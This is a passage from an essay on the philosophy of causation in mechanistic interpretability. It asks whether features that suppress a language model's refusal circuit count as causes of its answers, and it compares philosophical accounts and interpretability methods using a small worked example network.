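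This means that recognition may also control how much content arrives. Suppose the small network had a connection of this kind, with D's contribution multiplied by P:

O = max(0, P × D − 2S)

If D and P are 1 and S is silent, raising P to 1.1 raises O to 1.1. In the original network, raising P above 1 had no effect. The content still comes from D, but a small change in P now reaches O without passing through S. P would therefore pass the test for transmitting a mark. It would also count as a producer on Hall's account, because D and P would be jointly sufficient for O and P would act on O directly.

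The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe for Haiku doesn't settle whether the model has such a route, because their method takes the attention patterns as given. Another case in their paper shows that this can matter. When they suppressed some features during a harmful request, the model refused if they froze its attention patterns but kept complying if they let the patterns change.

### Models in which declining comes late

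Later work suggests that not all models decline by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models from five families. For each question, they took the score of the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that begins a refusal, which is a − r in the formula above. The sign of the result matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

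They then divided this margin among the model's attention heads and MLPs. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later and often did not outweigh them. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the questions that had no answer. For one such question, the final margin was 3.25, which makes the token for answering about 26 times as likely as the token for declining.

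Haiku declines by default and recognition removes that default, whereas in these models the tendency to answer builds up and declining has to correct it. The two findings may still be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer, passages that don't contain the answer, and problems with a supporting document removed, and a model may recognise every name in questions like these. They also measured whole heads and MLPs, which may contain features with opposite effects, and a silenced feature contributes nothing to the margin. But their results are a reason not to assume that most language models work like Haiku.

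Other work separates detecting an unfamiliar name from declining to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly distinguished fake names from real ones, but the direction made the model less likely to produce the words that begin a refusal. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was mostly preparing to repeat the name. A LessWrong post, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, similarly found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. Neither result contradicts the interventions on Haiku, but both show that a feature can track familiarity without controlling refusals, so researchers have to intervene on a feature to show that it controls them.

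### Verdicts on the recognition features

The table shows whether the "known answer" features cause the answer "Basketball" according to each position. It assumes that these features act only by suppressing the tendency to decline, and that the answer is the word the model produces rather than that word's score. None of these philosophers discusses this case, so the verdicts come from applying their accounts.

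| Position | Are the features a cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Yes, if the answer would have been different with the features inactive | Dependence between two distinct events is enough |
| Woodward | Yes | Some possible intervention on them changes the answer |
| Beebee | She can say yes | The features' activity and the answer are both events, though the silence between them causes nothing |
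| Dowe | No, only a quasi-cause | They work through something that doesn't happen |
| Mumford and Anjum | No | The power to produce "Basketball" belongs to other features |
| Hall | Yes as dependence, no as production | The answer needs them but doesn't come from them |
| Skow | No | They stop the refusal before it holds anything back |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Yes | Silence can be a link in production, and without the features the model would have declined |

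Lewis's and Woodward's accounts differ here because of how strongly the features were altered. Woodward's account counts the features as a cause of the answer because setting them to −20 times their usual value changes it. Lewis's account depends on what would have happened without the features, and his later theory counts only "not-too-distant" alterations. Setting the features to −20 times their usual value is probably too distant.

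Dowe's verdict also assumes that his theory can apply to the flow of contributions in a network, not just to the charges in a chip. Skow's verdict depends on timing. The model answers in its first word, so it had not begun to decline in an earlier pass.

The verdicts are different for the features specific to Michael Jordan, which suppress "can't answer" but also promote "Basketball" through a separate pathway. Each position in the table can count these features as causes because they promote "Basketball", whether or not it also counts them as causes because they suppress "can't answer". "Recognising the name causes the answer" is therefore ambiguous in this model, since "recognising the name" may refer to features that represent this particular person or to features that represent only that the model is likely to know the answer.

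### What further experiments could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has yet measured well. Mumford and Anjum's verdict would change if the features cancelled the push towards declining instead of silencing it at its source. The existing data favour silencing, since the "can't answer" features were at no more than 10% of their level for Batkin when the question was about Jordan. A researcher could check whether anything cancels the remainder by measuring what later components add to the score for an apology.

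Testing whether the dependence is stable in Woodward's sense would require many more than four names. A researcher could take several thousand people about whom the model answers correctly, replace the "known answer" features' values with those from the Batkin question, which would also avoid extreme negative values, and count how often the model declines. If the model declined for nearly every name and phrasing, the dependence would be about as stable as in the lactose case. If it declined for only a tenth of them, the Jordan example would be a poor guide to how the model usually works.

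A researcher could also test the route through attention by raising the "known answer" features twice, once with the model's attention frozen and once with it free to change, and comparing how often the model answers correctly. If the correct answers appeared only when attention could change, the features would do more than remove an obstacle, and Hall would have reason to count them as producers.

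Suppose these experiments showed that the features silence the suppressor completely, that the answer depends on them for 95% of names, and that no other route exists. Lewis, Woodward and Hall would still call the features causes, and Dowe would call them quasi-causes. Skow would say that they block a refusal rather than interrupt one, because a higher percentage doesn't change when the suppressor would have acted.

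Experiments also can't determine which features to group together, and Hall's verdict on production depends on that choice. Lindsey and colleagues sorted individual features by hand into the groups above. If a researcher treated the "known answer" and "can't answer" features as a single component that represents whether the model should answer, Hall could count that component as a producer of the answer.

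## What interpretability researchers mean by a mechanism

Interpretability researchers commonly call a circuit like the one for recognising names a mechanism. They define "mechanism" in several ways, and whether they are committed to saying that the "known answer" features cause the answer depends on the definition. Most of the definitions count any component that the output depends on as part of the mechanism. One definition uses wording from Salmon, who thought that a continuous process must link a cause to its effect.

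### The definitions of 2024

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers research that explains a network's outputs through causal mechanisms inside it. The other three cover any study of a model's activations or weights, any work by one research community with roots in AI safety, and interpretability research in general.

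Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, that matter most to a classifier. He didn't need a theory of causation to draw that distinction, and this is part of the reason for the confusion over what "mechanism" means.

Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism, in the narrow use of the term, as a function that turns some variables of a causal model into others. The small network's equations for S and O are two such functions. P is an input to the first and S is an input to the second, so a double preventer qualifies. This holds even when S is silent, because a function can take 0 as an input.

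Mueller and colleagues take their idea of a causal chain from Lewis, quoting his definition of dependence and his account of a chain, so P qualifies for the reason Lewis would give. They also set the field the demanding goal of a complete causal graph that explains how a model will behave on new inputs. Such a graph of the small network would have to include P, because without P it would wrongly predict that O is off whenever T is on.

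Saphra and Wiegreffe say that few researchers have adopted this end-to-end standard, which would exclude most early work. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed an earlier "A". To meet the standard, a researcher would also have to explain how the model recognizes the text as a repeating pattern and how the head's output leads to the prediction. The standard requires an explanation to cover the whole pathway, but it doesn't settle whether a silent component can be one of the links.

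In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that a mechanistic explanation describes the organised parts and activities that produce or maintain a phenomenon, and that researchers identify those parts by intervening on them. They adopt Woodward's definition of a direct cause, under which P is a direct cause of S but not of O. P therefore belongs to the mechanism as an earlier step. The word "maintain" also suits P, since P keeps S from shutting O off.

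But Millière and Buckner also describe the parts of a mechanism as transmitting causal influence through the system, which is closer to Salmon's account. The two descriptions agree unless a component works by suppression. P passes the intervention test, but while S is silent, it transmits nothing to O.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms. This means describing a network's functional organisation, which is the organised activities of its functionally relevant components. They count any structure that serves a specific function as a component. P qualifies under this definition too, because it serves the function of silencing a suppressor.

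Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but Olah's team summarised it in two sentences about filters that build lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. To test this account, a member of the team built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false account would probably have failed.

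How severe such a test is for double prevention depends on the inputs. Suppose a copy of the small network leaves out T, P and S, so that O = D. The copy gives the right output for seven of the eight input combinations, failing only when D and T are on and P is off. It will therefore pass every test in which P is on.

### Production and intervention in the philosophy of mechanism

Philosophers of biology had already combined these two ideas. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a final one. They held that a complete description shows productive continuity, meaning that each stage gives rise to the next without gaps.

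Craver's later book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) relies on intervention instead. Roughly, a part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. This criterion builds on Woodward's account of causation and doesn't require anything to pass between the stages. The "known answer" features seem to meet both conditions, since suppressing them stops the model from answering, and a question about a familiar person activates them.

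Any account of biological mechanisms has to deal with inhibition. Craver's main example is long-term potentiation, in which repeated signals strengthen the connection between two nerve cells. In a resting cell, magnesium ions plug a channel that calcium would otherwise flow through. Electrical excitation of the cell removes the magnesium but doesn't supply the calcium, which then enters through the unblocked channel, and the connection grows stronger.

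For an interventionist, the removal of the magnesium blocking the calcium is an ordinary step in the mechanism. A defender of productive continuity could describe it as a series of positive activities, with magnesium moving out and calcium moving in. But the magnesium doesn't push the calcium, so the description still lacks a productive link between the two movements.

Some philosophers explicitly allow for such steps. In *The New Mechanical Philosophy* (2017), Stuart Glennan distinguishes causal production from causal relevance, much as Hall distinguishes production from dependence. An absence can therefore be relevant to an outcome without producing it. Barros argues that accounts of mechanistic explanation must include prevention and omission, and works out how each variety would fit into the leading accounts.

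Interpretability researchers tend to cite the two traditions together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon, then names support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations. It also argues that a network need not have one true division into parts, and that the best division depends on what researchers want to do. If so, whether a double preventer counts as a producer on Hall's account will depend on researchers' purposes, because it depends on how they group components.

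### A causal chain without gaps

The definition in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to requiring production. For them, an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, makes testable predictions and is "causal-mechanistic". The last condition requires "a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, without any unexplained gaps", and they cite Salmon in support. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), repeats the requirement.

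If "continuous" has Salmon's meaning, the route from P to O doesn't qualify, because S sends nothing to O. But the definition rules out only unexplained gaps, and this gap is explained, since S is inactive because P outweighed T. For the same kind of explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite Woodward and Lewis, who would both accept P as a cause. The citations therefore don't settle whether a double preventer qualifies.

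Another part of their paper suggests that it does. They call an explanation faithful to a model to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the model's own. By this standard, an explanation has to be right about 0s as well as 1s. If it left out P, it would imply that S is 1 on the run with all three inputs on, when S is actually 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement is therefore easier to read as a demand for complete explanations than for a continuous process.

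### From definitions to standards of evidence

Later work has been more concerned with the evidence that a claim about a mechanism needs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, say that the field inherited its causal commitments from Machamer, Darden and Craver and from Woodward. They sort claims into three levels, following Judea Pearl:

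- association, or whether two quantities vary together
- intervention, or what changing one quantity does to another across a set of inputs
- counterfactuals, or what a change would have done on one particular input

Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often describe evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. For example, ablating a circuit may change the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but this doesn't show that the circuit alone is responsible for that behaviour.

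The difference between the second and third levels matters in the small network. On the run with all three inputs on, zeroing either D or P lowers O by 1. Averaged over all eight combinations of inputs, zeroing D lowers O by 3/8 and zeroing P lowers it by 1/8, because P matters only when D and T are both on. A researcher who reports the average could dismiss P as minor, although the output on some runs depends on it completely. None of the three levels requires a process between cause and effect, so P counts as a cause wherever the relevant intervention changes O.

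An ablation result also does not settle what a component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which ablation can establish, from causal role. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. The brief silencing disturbed circuits further along, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does.

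Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a component's role by stating what operation it performs and testing what follows from that. We can do this for P. If P supplied part of O's activation, raising P above 1 should raise O, but it doesn't. If P works only by silencing S, removing P while holding S at 0 should leave O on, and it does. These interventions alone are enough to distinguish P from D.

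Hu and colleagues add that researchers need to know how the components' roles depend on one another, as well as what each role is. In mice planning a movement, activity in one half of the brain recovered after researchers briefly silenced it, but not after they silenced both halves. Each half could evidently restore the other's activity, and researchers could not have learned this by silencing only one half.

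Other recent definitions still use the language of production. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, units or transformations that "together produce" a behaviour. They say that the connections in a circuit represent information flow or transformation. This need not exclude a silent suppressor, because silence can carry information. Someone who knows that D is on can tell whether O is on from whether S is 0 or 1.

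*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines an internal mechanism as the causal relationship between a model's components and its inputs for a given behaviour. P meets this definition if dependence is a causal relationship, which is the point in dispute.

### Methods that test dependence

Ablation and activation patching test dependence directly, since in both a researcher changes a component and records the effect on the output. Causal abstraction extends this test to whole explanations. The researcher writes a simple high-level model of what the network is thought to be doing, pairs the model's variables with parts of the network, and checks whether the model and the network respond alike to corresponding changes.

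The main test is the interchange intervention. The researcher replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, and makes the corresponding replacement in the high-level model. If the outputs of the network and the model agree for every choice of inputs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

For the small network, the high-level model could have a variable called "blocked":

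blocked = T and not P

answer = D and not blocked

We pair "blocked" with S and "answer" with O. Suppose the first input has D, T and P on and the second has only D and T on. Copying S from the second run into the first sets S to 1 and turns O off. Copying "blocked" likewise turns "answer" off. The eight possible inputs give 64 ordered pairs, and the two models agree on all of them.

But we could also write the high-level model with the opposite variable:

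permitted = P or not T

answer = D and permitted

If we pair "permitted" with S, so that it is true exactly when S is 0, this model passes the same 64 tests. The first model requires the absence of a block to produce the answer, while the second requires the presence of a permission, which P can supply. Interchange interventions establish what O depends on, but they can't determine which description of the intermediate steps is better, because the two models make the same predictions under every change we can test.

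*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out another limitation: one model either is or isn't a causal abstraction of another, although explanations can be better or worse. Suppose we add an input where T is 3 and D and P are 1. T then outweighs P and turns O off, but both high-level models predict that O stays on. Strictly, neither is still an abstraction, even though both remain right about the original eight inputs.

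Researchers also ask whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the field often considers a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient, and they give a score for each:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (normal performance)

D scores 1 for both necessity and sufficiency on the run with all three inputs on, if O is the measure of performance and 0 is the replacement value. P scores 1 for necessity but 0 for sufficiency, because it can't turn O on when D is off. The sufficiency score comes close to Hall's test for production, which depends on what an event could bring about with no other events around.

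The agreement depends on the replacement values. If they come from an input where only T is on, then S is 1 in the replacement run, and the smallest sufficient circuit is D, P and S together rather than D alone. The sufficiency score also differs from Hall's test in the default-on network, where ablating everything except D forces S to 0, overriding the bias that would have switched it on. Hall's test leaves the bias in place, which is why he needed extra constraints to exclude P.

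### Methods that add up contributions

Other methods divide an output among the components that were active. They take advantage of the residual stream, whose final state is the sum of everything written to it. If h₀ is the model's starting representation of a token and u holds the final weights for a possible next token, then, apart from some rescaling,

score of the token = u · h₀ + Σ (u · Attnₖ + u · MLPₖ)

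where the sum runs over all the layers. Direct logit attribution reads off one term of this sum, or splits an attention term further into its heads. In the small network, D's direct contribution to O is 1, and P's is 0 because P doesn't write to O.

Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, apply the same idea to earlier steps as well. They first replace the model's MLPs with a substitute made of learned features. The graph then shows the features that are active on one prompt, with a connection between two features whenever the first adds to or subtracts from the second's total. The size of the connection is

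contribution of feature i to feature j = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the first feature's activation and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, with the attention patterns held fixed. The contributions to a feature add up to its total, apart from its bias and any part of the model's computation that the learned features fail to capture.

When D, T and P are on, the graph of the small network contains D, T, P and O. S and its connections don't appear because S is inactive. The only connection left runs from D to O, so someone who saw only this graph would have no reason to think that P mattered.

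If we turn P off and draw the graph again, S appears and suppresses O. Comparing the two graphs shows that S was missing from the first because of P. Lindsey and colleagues found the name-recognition circuit through a similar comparison. They acknowledge that their method doesn't highlight inhibitory circuits by default, which makes it hard to explain why a model doesn't do something.

### Ablation and gradients compared

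Gradient methods fall between these two groups. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a component's value changes by a tiny amount. Multiplying it by the component's activation gives a score that is cheap to compute for every component at once. For P, the chain rule gives

P × (rate of change of O with S) × (rate of change of S with P) = 1 × (−2) × 0 = 0

The last factor is 0 because the total at S is −1, where the ReLU is flat. If the total were positive, that factor would be −2 and P's score would be 4. D's score is 1 × 1 = 1.

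Integrated gradients avoid the flat part by averaging the gradient over a range of values, usually from 0 to the actual one. If we move P from 0 to 1 while D and T stay on, the gradient is 4 between 0.25 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1, so P gets a score of 1. But if we move all three inputs up from 0 together, P is always large enough to keep S silent, and P's score is 0 again.

| Method, with D, T and P on | D | P |
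|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 1 | 1 |
| Direct contribution to O | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one input moved | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, all inputs moved together | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times activation is the standard linear estimate of the effect of ablation to zero. The estimate is exact for D because O increases linearly with D. For P it is wrong by 1, because reducing P changes O only once the reduction is large. The gradient of 0 for P may therefore be a failed measurement of dependence, rather than evidence that gradients measure production while ablation measures dependence.

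By contrast, P's direct contribution of 0 is exactly right as a description of the terms in O's total, and no further experiment would correct it.

### Dependence alone, both notions or neither

If researchers are committed only to dependence, they should side with interventions when the two kinds of score disagree. Barez and colleagues do so in the framework they propose for evaluating interpretability methods. They treat the effects of interventions as the ground truth and grade a method's scores by how well they match. Where a score is meant to estimate such an effect, they also measure the error:

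error = average of |score − intervention effect|

On the run with all three inputs on, gradient times activation has an error of 0 for D and 1 for P. Under the framework, P's score counts as an error rather than a discovery that P has no causal connection to O. Janiak and colleagues reasoned similarly when they used interventions to show that one head's large direct contribution was misleading.

The word "produce" in so many of the definitions suggests that researchers are committed to both dependence and production, but the main evidence is what they choose to report. They want to know which components write the answer as well as which ones the answer needs, and they ask for sufficiency as well as necessity. Ablation gives D and P the same score on the run with everything on, so a researcher with no interest in anything like production could stop there.

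But none of this requires production to be a second causal relation. Researchers measure sufficiency by intervening, and Hu and colleagues' distinction between relevance and role separates D from P without mentioning a process. Researchers would show a real commitment to production if they refused to call a component a cause, even though ablating it changed the output, because its effect ran through a silent component. Of the definitions above, only Ayonrinde and Jaburi's could support such a refusal, and it also has a more natural reading that doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues treat the suppression of the "can't answer" features as part of the explanation of why Haiku answers.

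On the third reading, the field has no settled commitment. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, though it mentions causal abstraction as a recent proposal. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that work in the field rarely referred to causality.

Causal language now seems more common. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines ten papers from four areas of the field and finds that none has a section on the assumptions needed to draw causal conclusions. The papers often offer an ablation effect or a similar score as causal support without stating those assumptions. A second check of 30 papers, coded by two people, found the same general pattern, although the exact counts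 depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field.

These findings show that researchers have commitments about causation but are often unclear about them. Joshi and colleagues argue that saying a head mediates a behaviour, or that a feature controls a capability, is a claim about causal influence, whether or not the researcher defines "cause". A researcher who supports such a claim by changing the component and watching the output is relying on dependence.

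The third reading is right about a different kind of work, which reports only correlations. For example, a researcher might publish only the finding that a feature is active on familiar names. Many people would call this mechanistic interpretability because it describes the inside of a model, but it does not imply that the feature causes the model to answer. If the researcher then suppresses the feature and reports that the model stops answering, the claim is causal. The evidence for that claim is the same whether the feature supplies the answer or only inhibits a refusal.
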